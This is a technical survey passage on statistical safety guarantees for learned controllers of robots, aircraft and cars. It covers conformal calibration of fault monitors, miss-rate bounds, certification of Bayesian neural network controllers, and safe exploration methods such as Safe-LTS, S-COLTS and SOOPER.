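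The argument works for any score. In *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025), for instance, the score is the predicted probability that a robot's planned actions will make it spill a bottle, and a high value switches the robot to a fallback controller. Only the order of the scores matters, so multiplying them all by eight before calibration doesn't change when the system switches. Calibration therefore corrects for scale, but it cannot help if the score ranks dangerous drives below ordinary ones.

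The recorded drives should not be ones that trained the model, because networks tend to agree more on their training data. When faults are rare, examples are hard to spare for calibration. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) avoids setting any aside by using the distance to the nearest recorded failure as the score and calibrating it on the distances between the failures. The method is meant to work with as few as 25 failures, which a person can label by watching simulations and stopping each one when it becomes unsafe.

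### Which error the guarantee bounds

The team can apply the same ranking to ordinary drives. Suppose it has also recorded nine of those, with a highest score of 0.36.

| Recorded drives | Alarm rule | What the ranking guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Nine dangerous drives | score of 0.31 or more | misses 10% of dangerous drives on average |
| Nine ordinary drives | score above 0.36 | false alarms on 10% of ordinary drives on average |

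The rule based on ordinary drives would have missed one of the nine dangerous drives, and its guarantee doesn't limit how many it will miss in future. For example, if the score were a random number unrelated to the road, a monitor calibrated on ordinary drives for 5% false alarms would miss 95% of dangerous drives, while one calibrated on dangerous drives for 5% misses would raise false alarms on 95% of ordinary drives. The second monitor would be useless in practice, but the car would stay safe if its backup worked.

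Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold using familiar data, since examples of truly unfamiliar situations are by definition missing from the data. For each trajectory, they find the uncertainty level that only a small fraction of its steps exceed, then rank these levels to set the threshold. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates a robot's failure monitor on successful runs and, like UNISafe, bounds only false alarms. A safety certificate needs a limit on misses, which requires recorded faults.

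Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, calibrated a monitor this way for test pilots. They simulated a rudder manoeuvre on aircraft with randomly varied parameters until they had 50 runs in which the sideways acceleration reached its limit of 0.5 g. They calibrated on the score 0.25 s earlier, because an alarm at the moment of failure would be useless. They repeated this with ten calibration sets and tested on 500 runs, and the miss rate stayed below the chosen limit. A quarter of a second's warning gives a pilot very little time to react, but it may be enough for an automatic backup.

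Using the predicted acceleration as the score gave fewer false alarms than using the current acceleration, and calibration kept the misses near or below the limit in both cases. A designer can therefore set the threshold from the miss rate that the certificate allows, then measure the false alarms on ordinary runs. If there are too many, the designer needs a better score, because raising the threshold would invalidate the certificate.

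### Why too few faults mean a constant alarm

With nine recorded faults, a new fault has a 1/10 chance of taking each of the ten possible ranks. A monitor that uses only the ranking and raises no alarm at one or more ranks therefore misses at least 10% of faults. To guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, it has to raise an alarm every time, whatever the rank.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021) prove in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* that randomising the alarm does not solve this. With $N$ recorded faults and a permitted miss rate of $\epsilon$, any monitor based on the ranking has a false alarm rate of at least $1-(N+1)\epsilon$. For nine faults and a permitted miss rate of 5%, the false alarm rate is at least 50%.

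A monitor that doesn't always raise an alarm needs at least 19 recorded faults to guarantee a miss rate of at most 5%, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. With exactly 19 faults, the threshold is the lowest recorded score, so one unusual recording can cause many false alarms. Luo and colleagues found that about one and a half times the minimum is enough in practice, or roughly 30 faults for a 5% miss rate. In their tests on recorded traffic, mostly with about 50 dangerous situations, false alarms stayed below 1% in many settings.

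### Joining the miss rate to the planner's proof

Sinha and colleagues adapt this method to a monitor that checks a score at every step. In each calibration run, they record the score at the first step where the estimation error leaves the error set $E$. These scores form the set $A$, which has $|A|$ members. During operation, the monitor compares the present score $a_t$ with them and computes

$$q = \frac{(\text{number of scores in } A \text{ above } a_t) + 1}{|A|+1}.$$

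It raises the alarm if $q \le 1-\delta$, so it stays silent only when nearly all the recorded faults had higher scores. At a new first fault, $q$ is equally likely to take each of the $|A|+1$ values from $1/(|A|+1)$ to 1. More than $(1-\delta)(|A|+1) - 1$ of these values trigger the alarm, so the probability of a miss is less than

$$\delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1}.$$

With 49 recorded faults and $\delta = 0.03$, the bound is 0.03 + 0.02, or 5%. The monitor then stays silent only if at least 48 of the 49 faults had higher scores. The exact probability is 4%, because the ranks come in steps of 2%.

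Checking the score repeatedly does not weaken this bound. A miss can occur only if the monitor raises no alarm at the first fault, and each earlier check is another chance to raise one. The extra checks do, however, add false alarms.

The end-to-end bound follows in two steps. By the planner's theorem, the plant satisfies all its constraints unless a fault occurs and the monitor has not sounded by then. Therefore

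$$P(\text{violation}) \;\le\; P(\text{fault}) \times P(\text{miss} \mid \text{fault}) \;\le\; \delta + \frac{1}{|A|+1} + \text{TV}.$$

The last term, the total variation distance, accounts for any difference between the faults in the calibration runs and those in operation. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two fault distributions assign to the same event. The guarantee applies to a whole episode.

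Sinha and colleagues state that the extra term is zero if the environment stays the same and the calibration runs use the same planner, with a supervisor that knows the true state and starts the fallback at the first real fault. Their argument has a gap because it compares all calibration runs with only the deployed runs that had no alarm before the fault, and those deployed runs tend to have lower scores. The end-to-end bound still holds. If the planner ignored every alarm until the first fault, the run would have the same distribution as a calibration run, and a miss would still require a low score at the first fault, which the ranking argument covers.

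### The taxiing aircraft

Sinha and colleagues tested the complete system on an aircraft taxiing in the flight simulator X-Plane 11. A neural network used camera images to estimate the aircraft's heading and distance from the centre line. Its 40,000 training images all showed clear mornings. The aircraft had to stay within 6 m of the centre line, and its fallback was to brake to a stop. An estimate that was off by more than 7 degrees or 1.3 m counted as a fault.

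In about a third of the runs, visibility became poor after 13 to 19 seconds, to varying degrees, from causes such as darkness, rain, snow or motion blur. The network fails badly in such conditions. In a separate demonstration without the monitor, rain began after 20 seconds in each of 20 runs, and the aircraft left the runway every time.

The team calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The miss rate stayed below the theoretical bound at every setting, and false alarms were near zero for tolerances as low as 5%. With a tolerance of 10%, no run violated the constraints. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback stopped would otherwise have failed, and the other stops were unnecessary for safety.

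A second network, trained on the same clear-weather images, compressed and reconstructed each new image, and the reconstruction error served as the score. This score was not a measure of epistemic uncertainty in the Bayesian sense, so the theorem does not require a posterior or an ensemble, though either could supply the score.

The simulation also met the theorem's assumptions unusually well. The test weather came from the same distribution as the calibration weather, and the simulator provided the aircraft's true position, so the team could identify every fault. On a real runway, they would need a second, more accurate position sensor to identify faults in the calibration runs. If about 33 of the 100 runs contained a fault, the lowest miss rate the monitor could guarantee was 1/34, or 2.9%.

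### Testing the finished controller

*Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* applies conformal methods to a system whose backup has not been proven safe. A simulated car has to overtake a slower vehicle without hitting an oncoming one or leaving the road. Its nominal controller drives straight ahead and ignores both vehicles. Each of the five filters combines a learned safety value with a learned evasive policy and was trained from a different random seed.

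The first stage corrects the learned safety values. The team ran the evasive policy from 10,000 sampled states and measured how much the learned value overestimated the safety the policy achieved. The filter subtracts a high quantile of these overestimates from the learned value before deciding whether to switch.

| Controller | Share of 50 runs with a violation |
|---|---|
| Nominal controller alone | 46% |
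| Each filter alone | 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 22% |
| Ensemble that picks the safest filter at every step | 4% |
| Ensemble that keeps one filter until the danger has passed | 6% |

The difference between 2% and 6% is only two runs and could easily be chance. The ensemble's clearest benefit is that the worst filter did not spoil its performance. That filter had the largest correction and so switched the earliest. According to the study, early switches probably put the evasive policy in states that its training had rarely covered. Switching early to an unverified backup can therefore increase collisions.

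Correcting the threshold changes which states the car visits, so the original calibration may no longer apply. In the second stage, the team therefore holds the finished controller fixed, runs it from $N$ new random starting states and counts the $k$ runs with a violation. It then models the probability of a safe run with a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. For example, two violations in 50 runs give 95% confidence that the violation rate is below about 12%.

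In the published proof, the error level is chosen after the violations are counted, which the ranking argument does not allow. The confidence limit is still valid because it equals the standard exact limit for a proportion. The limit applies to the whole controller and requires no proof about the backup, but it holds only for starting states drawn from the same distribution as those in the test.

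Testing the finished controller can also take no more runs than calibrating on faults. If one run in 100 contains a fault, the team needs about 4,900 runs to record 49 natural faults. A 5% miss rate then limits violations to 0.05% of runs. If the finished controller instead completed 4,900 runs without a violation, the team could be 95% confident that its violation rate was below about 0.06%. Calibrating on faults takes fewer runs only if the team can provoke them, for example by testing in bad weather, and the certificate then holds only if provoked faults have the same scores as natural ones.

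### New faults and changes that the controller causes

Suppose 20% of the faults in operation come from a dirty lens, which never occurred in the calibration runs and leaves the score low. If the monitor misses all of these and 5% of the others, its overall miss rate is 24%. The bound allows for this because its extra term can be as large as 20 percentage points, but the size of that term cannot be determined from the calibration data. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot bound it tightly without further assumptions.

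A good average can also hide poor performance on a known kind of fault, such as the block in the maze experiment. Luo and colleagues' method builds on a form of conformal prediction that gives a separate guarantee for each category. With seven kinds of poor visibility, a 5% limit for each would require at least 19 faults per kind, or 133 in total. Because the monitor does not identify which kind is present, it would have to use the lowest of the seven thresholds.

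The controller can also change the distribution. *Who Moved My Distribution?* (2025) describes how a more cautious controller makes the people or vehicles around it behave differently, so the data that justified the new safety margin no longer match their behavior. If a car leaves a larger gap, other drivers may cut in more often. The supervisor in the aircraft study avoids part of this problem because its calibration runs use the final planner and fallback. But its guarantee covers only the first fault, because the fallback takes the plant to states that the recorded scores do not represent.

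Two recent papers propose ways to account for such changes. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) bounds how much the scores can shift when the controller changes and uses that bound to add a margin to the old threshold. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) starts from a policy known to be safe and notes that corrections for a changed distribution usually need quantities such as the ratio between the old and new probabilities, which are hard to calculate for high-dimensional data such as images. Until such methods are practical for camera-based controllers, a designer who changes the planner or the threshold of an unverified filter should collect new calibration runs.

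### Average guarantees and repeated runs

The 5% bound applies to the miss rate averaged over all the calibration sets the team might have recorded, but the team has only one. With 49 faults and $\delta = 0.03$, about 29% of possible calibration sets produce a monitor that misses more than 5% of faults, and about 4% produce one that misses more than 10%. With its one set, the team can be 95% confident only that the miss rate is below about 9%.

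Luo and colleagues give a standard formula for a guarantee about one particular calibration set. The formula requires about 600 faults to establish a 5% miss rate with 95% confidence. An exact calculation requires only 59 if the threshold is the lowest of the $N$ recorded scores, because the probability that the miss rate exceeds 5% is then $0.95^N$, which falls below 5% at $N = 59$.

Risk also builds up over repeated runs, as it does with any per-episode bound. If a third of runs contain a fault and the monitor misses 5% of those faults, the chance of at least one violation in 100 independent runs can be as high as 81%.

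For a fleet, the two problems combine. Luo and colleagues observe that their guarantee suits an individual driver better than a company with many vehicles, because a driver will rarely face more than one collision, while a company's misses may be correlated. They found little correlation in two sets of driving data. But if every car uses the same threshold, an unlucky calibration set affects them all, and driving more cars does not average out the effect. A manufacturer therefore needs a guarantee for the specific calibration set it used, as well as a limit on the total number of runs.

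## Continuing to learn and sample inside a certified set

A designer who changes an unverified controller has to recalibrate its trigger, which makes learning during operation impractical. A controller can keep learning without recalibration if a proof already covers every action it might take. Such a controller can even choose its actions at random, as posterior sampling does.

### What randomness adds to a proof

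A proof that a sampling controller is always safe has to cover every action it could draw, however unlikely, whereas a proof for a fixed controller only has to follow one action in each state and the possible disturbances. Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues (2021) point out in *Infinite Time Horizon Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks* that this makes Bayesian neural networks unsafe by default. The networks' weights usually have Gaussian distributions, which are unbounded, so there is nearly always a small chance of drawing a network that takes an unsafe action.

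A probabilistic certificate has to account for how this risk accumulates over time. Keeping the total risk over 1,000 independent steps below 1% requires a risk of about 0.001% per step. The total risk also depends on how often the controller draws a network. If one network in 1,000 is unsafe and crashes the plant as soon as it acts, a controller that draws one network per episode crashes the plant in 0.1% of episodes. Drawing a new network at each of 1,000 steps raises that to 63%.

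A fixed switching rule avoids this work if it checks the next state. The proof of the one-step rule already holds for every proposed action, so the performance controller can propose actions at random without any further verification. But a fixed rule that only compares an ensemble's score with a threshold is harder to verify than a random controller that can draw only from actions proved safe. The verifier has to find every state in which the score stays low and show that the performance controller acts safely there, which means analysing several neural networks at once.

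### Limiting which networks the controller can draw

Lechner and colleagues make a random controller safe in every run by restricting the draw. They assume a plant with exactly known equations and no noise, controlled by a Bayesian neural network. A set $W$ contains every network whose weights all lie within a distance $\epsilon$ of their posterior means. The method looks for a set of states that contains every starting state and no unsafe state, and that the plant cannot leave whichever network in $W$ the controller draws:

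1. A second, ordinary network learns to mark a candidate set of states.
2. A solver searches for counterexamples, such as a marked state and a network in $W$ that together lead to an unmarked state.
3. If the solver finds a counterexample, the program adds it to the training data and retrains the marking network.
4. If the solver proves that there are none, the candidate set is a certificate, and the search continues with a larger $\epsilon$.

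In operation, the controller rejects any draw outside $W$ and draws again. The certificate has no time limit, and it holds even if the controller draws a new network at every step.

The team tested two networks on each of three small control tasks, one with random weights in all layers and the other with random weights only from the second layer on. The table gives the largest distance $\epsilon$ they could prove safe, in standard deviations $\sigma$ of the weights, and the computing time.

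| Task | Random weights from the second layer on | Random weights in all layers |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable linear system, 2 state variables | 2σ, 760 s | 0.5σ, 96 s |
| Inverted pendulum, 2 state variables | 2σ, 40 s | 1.5σ, 877 s |
| Avoiding an intruder, 3 state variables | 2σ, 154 s | 1.5σ, 225 s |

Retraining on counterexamples was essential. Without it, the method succeeded in only one of the six cases, at 0.2σ.

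Rejecting whole networks can be slow. If a network has 200 independent Gaussian weights and each has to lie within 2σ of its mean, only about one draw in 11,000 passes. The controller can instead redraw each weight that falls outside its range, which gives the same distribution and takes few extra draws. A narrow set also limits exploration. A weight keeps 88% of its standard deviation when its distribution is cut off at 2σ, but only 28% at 0.5σ.

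The method scales poorly, and Lechner and colleagues note that all verification of neural networks in feedback loops has this problem. The tests used systems with at most three state variables and piecewise linear equations of motion. When the search runs out of time, the published algorithm returns "unsafe", although it has only failed to find a proof of safety.

The controller can keep learning inside $W$. It explores with networks drawn from $W$, and after each training update the program moves the mean weights back into $W$ if they have left it. The certificate remains valid without a new proof as long as later draws also stay inside the original $W$.

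The certificate assumes that the plant's equations are known, so it does not cover uncertainty about them. Without that assumption, the proof for the braking car has to hold on all three roads. If the car draws a deceleration and brakes accordingly, the only draw it can keep is 4 m/s², so it always brakes at 50 m and has nothing left to sample.

### Certifying a controller on a learned Bayesian model

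Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, study a fixed controller on a plant whose model is a Bayesian neural network learned from data. They compute a lower bound on the reach-avoid probability, which is the probability that the plant reaches a goal region within $N$ steps without first entering an unsafe state. This probability follows a recursion that starts at the last step and works backwards:

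$$V_N(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x), \qquad V_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\;\mathbb{E}\big[V_{k+1}(x')\big].$$

Here $\mathbf{1}_G(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is in the goal region and 0 otherwise, $\mathbf{1}_S(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a safe state outside the goal region and 0 otherwise, and $x'$ is the random next state.

Nobody can calculate this expectation exactly for a Bayesian neural network, so the program divides the states into small boxes. For each box, it draws weights from the posterior and widens each draw into a small range of weights. It then bounds all the next states that weights in the range could predict from states in the box. It keeps the range if all these next states have a lower bound of at least $v$. The new bound for the box is $v$ times the posterior probability of all the ranges it kept, times a factor that allows for noise.

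With the published settings, the noise factor is 0.99 per state variable, or 0.96 per step for four variables. By this formula, the bound for a state at least ten steps from the goal cannot exceed 0.67, however good the controller is.

The main tests used a simulated puck that had to reach a goal among obstacles. Its state had four variables, two for position and two for velocity. The same recursion can choose the actions that maximise the bound, which gives the controller listed in the table as the synthesised controller.

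| Obstacles | Average lower bound, learned → synthesised controller | States with a bound above zero | Successful simulated runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.21 → 0.79 | 64% → 81% | 79% → 94% |
| Three | 0.19 → 0.60 | 48% → 62% | 81% → 94% |
| Five, in a zigzag | 0.19 → 0.71 | 19% → 91% | 82% → 100% |

A controller trained only for reward can therefore work fairly well and still be almost impossible to certify. The synthesis recursion, as printed, weights each group of next states by the upper end of its probability range, so it does not give a lower bound. A designer should therefore run the certification recursion, which uses the lower end, on the finished controller.

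Certifying 50 steps took six hours on 90 logical processor cores. With $n$ state variables and $m$ boxes per variable, the program evaluates about $N m^n$ boxes over $N$ steps. Four variables with 50 boxes each require about 310 million evaluations over 50 steps, and a fifth variable would multiply that number by 50. *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, includes a car with 25 dimensions but analyzes only a single step. Deeper models also weaken the bound. The average bound fell from 0.81 with one layer to 0.62 with three. Drawing more weights raised the three-layer average to 0.87 but took 1.5 times as long to compute.

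The bound is valid only for the posterior that the program used, and an overconfident posterior produces a better certificate. Wicker and colleagues compared two ways of approximating the posterior. Variational inference, which tends to underestimate uncertainty, gave 5 to 10 times less epistemic uncertainty than the other method. The average bound for the learned controller was 0.40 with variational inference and 0.21 with the more conservative method.

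More seriously, the model draws new weights at every step, whereas a real plant has one set of dynamics. As with cautious MPC, this can make braking at 31 m look about 98% safe when it is only 60% safe. A lower bound of 0.95 could therefore be correct for the model and still badly overstate the car's safety.

### Sampling the reward but not the constraint

A sampler can avoid these calculations if a separate check limits its choices. Moradipari, Amani and colleagues (2019), in *Safe Linear Thompson Sampling with Side Information*, do this for repeated one-step decisions. An action $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers. Its average reward is $x^\top\theta$, and it is safe if $x^\top\mu \le C$. The limit $C$ is known, while $\theta$ and $\mu$ are not. After each action, the learner receives noisy measurements of both quantities. Each round of the algorithm, Safe-LTS, has four steps:

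1. It estimates $\theta$ and $\mu$ from the measurements so far.
2. It finds the actions that are safe for every plausible $\mu$, which form the inner safe set.
3. It draws a random value for $\theta$ around the estimate.
4. It takes the action in the inner safe set with the highest reward under the drawn $\theta$.

The inner safe set contains the actions with

$$x^\top\hat\mu_t + \beta_t\lVert x\rVert_{V_t^{-1}} \le C,$$

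where $\hat\mu_t$ is the estimate of $\mu$ and the second term is an error margin that shrinks in directions the learner has already tried. Suppose $x$ is the power of a heater, from 0 to 1, the limit is 0.6 and the true $\mu$ is 1. If the data allow any $\mu$ from 0.8 to 1.2, the learner uses at most 0.6/1.2 = 0.5. Once they narrow the range to between 0.95 and 1.05, it can use up to 0.57.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the confidence sets hold in every round, so every action is safe. The draw affects only which safe action the learner takes. This is rule A applied to one-step decisions, with a sampler as the performance controller.

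Over $T$ rounds, the regret is of order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ up to logarithms, the same as for linear Thompson sampling without constraints. The safe starting action is zero, which meets the limit because $C$ is positive. The random draw must be wider by a factor of $1 + 2LS/C$, where $L$ bounds the size of the actions and $S$ the size of the unknown parameters. With $L = S = 1$, this factor is 5 for $C = 0.5$ and 21 for $C = 0.1$. The best action may lie outside the inner safe set at first, and the wider draw makes the learner try actions near the edge often enough to enlarge the set.

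In simulations with four-dimensional actions, Safe-LTS's regret grew about as fast as that of a sampler that knew the true safe set. A simple non-random method using the same inner safe set did much worse on one constructed problem. A version of that method with a widened confidence set also failed on this problem but beat Safe-LTS on many others, so random sampling is not always better.

### S-COLTS: returning to a known safe action

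S-COLTS, the algorithm of Gangrade and Saligrama that has no violations if it knows one safe action, samples the constraints as well. It combines both designs, because it takes the safe action while uncertainty is high and samples the rest of the time:

1. The learner repeats the safe action until it has a lower bound $\Gamma_0$ on that action's distance from the limit, accurate to within a factor of two.
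2. In any later round where the uncertainty about the safe action exceeds $\Gamma_0/3$, the learner takes the safe action again.
3. Otherwise it draws random values for the reward and the constraints and finds the best action $b$ under these values.
4. It moves $b$ towards the safe action until the result is safe for every plausible constraint, then takes that action.

In the heater example, let the safe action be 0.2 and the sampled choice 0.7. If $\mu$ could be as high as 1.2, the heater can use at most 0.5, so the learner goes 60% of the way from 0.2 to 0.7. The formula in the paper's text is correct, but the pseudocode leaves out the safe action's share and would play 60% of 0.7, or 0.42. This omission is harmless only if the safe action is zero.

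The final check uses a confidence set, so the safety guarantee holds whatever distribution the random draws have. A designer can therefore use smaller draws than the regret proof requires, as Gangrade and Saligrama recommend in practice. The random constraints also make the optimisation faster because they are linear. Earlier methods optimise directly over the curved inner safe set, which can take ten times as long.

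The reward and constraint estimates also need to share a random draw. S-COLTS uses one random vector to raise the estimated reward and loosen the estimated constraints in the same direction, so the truly best action often appears both allowed and attractive. With independent draws, each additional constraint adds another chance that this action is excluded.

Repeating the safe action adds a fixed amount of regret, of order $\Delta d^2/\Gamma^2$, to the regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ described earlier. Here $\Delta$ is the reward lost by playing the safe action and $\Gamma$ is its distance from the limit. Reducing $\Gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.05 makes this fixed amount 100 times larger. A designer who can choose among several safe actions should therefore avoid one that only just meets the limit.

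Neither algorithm models a plant whose state changes from step to step. An engineer could treat each episode as one decision, for example by choosing the controller's settings before it starts, but only if the safety limit is close to linear in those settings.

### A sampled model behind a barrier filter

Luo, Sun and Kapoor (2022), in *Sample-efficient Safe Learning for Online Nonlinear Control with Control Barrier Functions*, bring the idea to a moving plant. The plant follows a known model plus an unknown part $W\phi(x,u)$ and Gaussian noise, where $\phi$ is a known list of functions and the matrix $W$ is unknown. At the start of each episode, the algorithm draws one $W$ from the posterior, restricted to a confidence set. A planner uses the drawn model to choose actions with low cost. At every step, a filter replaces the planned action with the closest one that satisfies

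$$h(\text{predicted next state}) - m \;\ge\; (1-\eta)\,h(x),$$

where $h$ is a barrier function that is negative at unsafe states, $m$ is a margin for noise and $\eta$ is between 0 and 1. Without an approximation that makes this condition linear in the action, the filter may be too slow to run at every step.

The filter's prediction comes from the same sampled model as the plan, so the filter can approve an action that is unsafe on the real plant. The theorem limits this error by assuming enough initial data that every model in the confidence set predicts the next state to within roughly $\epsilon$. If $L$ limits how fast $h$ changes with the state, each step can lose up to $L\epsilon$ more than the filter allows, and $h$ can fall to about $-L\epsilon/\eta$. With $L = 1$, $\epsilon = 5$ cm and $\eta = 0.1$, a robot could go half a metre past its limit. A designer can fix this by adding $L\epsilon$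 to the margin $m$, as long as some action still satisfies the stricter condition.

The expected regret over $T$ episodes is of order $\sqrt{T}$. The proof uses the most optimistic model in the confidence set, but the algorithm draws one at random, so the theorem does not directly cover the sampling version. The noise margin $m$ also covers only one episode at a time. To keep the failure probability at $\delta$ over 1,000 episodes, the designer has to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/1000$ in the formula for $m$, which increases $m$ by about 30% for two state variables, 100 steps and $\delta = 0.01$.

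In one simulation, a robot crossed an area with unknown wind. After ten episodes, the sampler scored −118.6, close to the −117.6 of a planner that knew the wind. A version that always used the average model scored −152.0, because it never found a region with a strong helpful wind. These runs show the benefit of exploring, but they had no obstacles, so they do not test the filter.

| Method | Regret | Violations | What it needs at the start |
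|---|---|---|---|
| Safe-LTS | order $d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$ | none, with probability $1-\delta$ | the zero action, which is safe by assumption |
| S-COLTS | order $(1+\Delta/\Gamma)\,d^{3/2}\sqrt{T}$, plus a fixed cost | none, with probability $1-\delta$ | one action known to be safe, with some distance from the limit |
| Sampled model with a barrier filter | order $\sqrt{T}$, for the optimistic version | $h$ can fall to about $-L\epsilon/\eta$ | a safe starting state and an accurate initial model |

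The barrier filter has no known safe action to fall back on. Luo, Sun and Kapoor acknowledge that it may find no solution, for instance when the robot starts at the edge of the safe set. They cite work that builds the barrier function from an evasive manoeuvre, which amounts to adding a backup controller.

### Whether a fallback prevents learning

A fallback can stop the controller from learning about the situations that trigger it. Suppose the models in a delivery robot's ensemble disagree about steep ramps, so the backup stops the robot at the foot of each one. The robot collects no data on steep ramps, so the disagreement stays high and the backup takes over again at the next ramp. A controller that sampled its actions would eventually drive up a steep ramp and collect that data.

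How serious this is depends on what the permitted actions reveal. In the car example, the backup brakes fully, which measures the uncertain quantity. Safe-LTS and S-COLTS rely on the constraint being linear, so a cautious action provides information about a bolder one in the same direction. Similarly, the robot could learn about steep ramps from gentle ones if its grip changes gradually with the slope. If its wheels suddenly start to slip at a certain angle, it learns little about steep ramps from gentle ones and needs another source of information.

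### Asking a mentor

That source can be a mentor, a person or program that can take over and show what to do. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an idealised agent that learns alongside a mentor and judges its options by the most pessimistic models it still considers plausible. The agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor. It also avoids causing any unprecedented event of a given complexity, with a probability that the designer can set as close to one as they like, and it doesn't need a definition of "bad" to do so. The agent can practically be computed only for very simple classes of models.

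*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) gives a simpler algorithm for a more specific problem. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. Each action has some probability of avoiding an irreparable mistake. The agent's score is the product of these probabilities, which is its chance of finishing the run without such a mistake. Its regret is the mentor's score minus its own.

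This is much stricter than ordinary regret. Suppose the agent's extra risk at step $t$ is $0.1/\sqrt{t}$. Over 10,000 steps the average extra risk is only 0.002, and it keeps falling, but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe during the run. Plaut and colleagues therefore require both the total extra risk and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the run gets longer.

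To learn from the mentor's answers, the agent needs an assumption that links situations, which here is that copying the mentor's action from situation $x'$ to situation $x$ adds a risk of at most $L\lVert x - x'\rVert$. With $L = 0.1$, copying an action from a situation 0.01 away adds at most 0.001 to the risk.

This assumption alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm that asks the mentor for help on a vanishing share of steps is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. If the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough for ordinary online learning, both the total regret and the rate of asking can approach zero. The agent needs no safe policy at the start and never observes the risks themselves.

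A mentor who can drive the robot up the ramp provides the missing data without a dangerous trial. A verified backup could also act as the mentor, and it would respond faster than a person. But the guarantee is only that the robot will match its mentor, so the mentor must be able to both do the task and avoid accidents. If the mentor always stopped at the foot of the ramp, the robot would learn to stop there by itself.

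### Exploring while the fallback remains affordable

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) introduces SOOPER, a method that lets a controller improve on its fallback without a mentor. SOOPER starts with a cautious fallback policy obtained from a simulator or recorded data. Safety means keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a budget $d$, with later costs counting for less. At each step, the program adds the cost so far to a prediction of the remaining cost, assuming the learned policy takes its proposed action and the cautious policy acts from then on. The prediction includes a penalty for epistemic uncertainty. The learned policy acts if the sum is below $d$, and the cautious policy acts otherwise.

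Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. After the proposed action, the cautious policy would add an expected cost of 4.5, and the uncertainty penalty is 2. The sum is 10.5, which exceeds the budget, so the cautious policy acts instead. If more data reduce the penalty to 1, the sum falls to 9.5 and the learned policy can take the proposed action.

The learned policy trains on runs simulated with the learned model, with a bonus for visiting uncertain states. A run ends as soon as the cautious policy would take over, and the learner then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would get from there. If a takeover is worth 40 and another safe route is worth 60, training favors the other route, so the learned policy relies less on the fallback when it can do better. Wendl and colleagues prove a bound on the total regret during learning, whereas some earlier safe methods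 guaranteed only a good final policy. SOOPER outperformed competing methods in both safety and reward on simulated benchmarks, and the team also tested it on hardware.

The uncertainty penalty in the theorem can be too large to use. With a discount factor of 0.99, four state variables, a noise level of 0.1, a confidence multiplier of 2 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the formula multiplies the model's uncertainty by about 5,900. An uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would add 594 to the predicted cost, although no episode can cost more than 100. The cautious policy would almost always be in control, so a designer would need a smaller penalty, which the theorem does not cover.

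When the plant is noisy, SOOPER's switching rule can also let the average cost exceed the budget. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cautious policy incurs a cost of either 0 or 18 with equal probability, depending on early noise. Its expected cost is 9, which is within the budget. In the runs where the cautious policy would incur 0, SOOPER lets the learned policy incur almost 10. The other runs still incur 18, so the average rises to nearly 14. One remedy is to add up the extra cost each learned action is expected to incur compared with the cautious policy, and to limit this sum to 1, the difference between the budget and the cautious policy's expected cost at the start. With an accurate model, the expected total cost then stays within 10.
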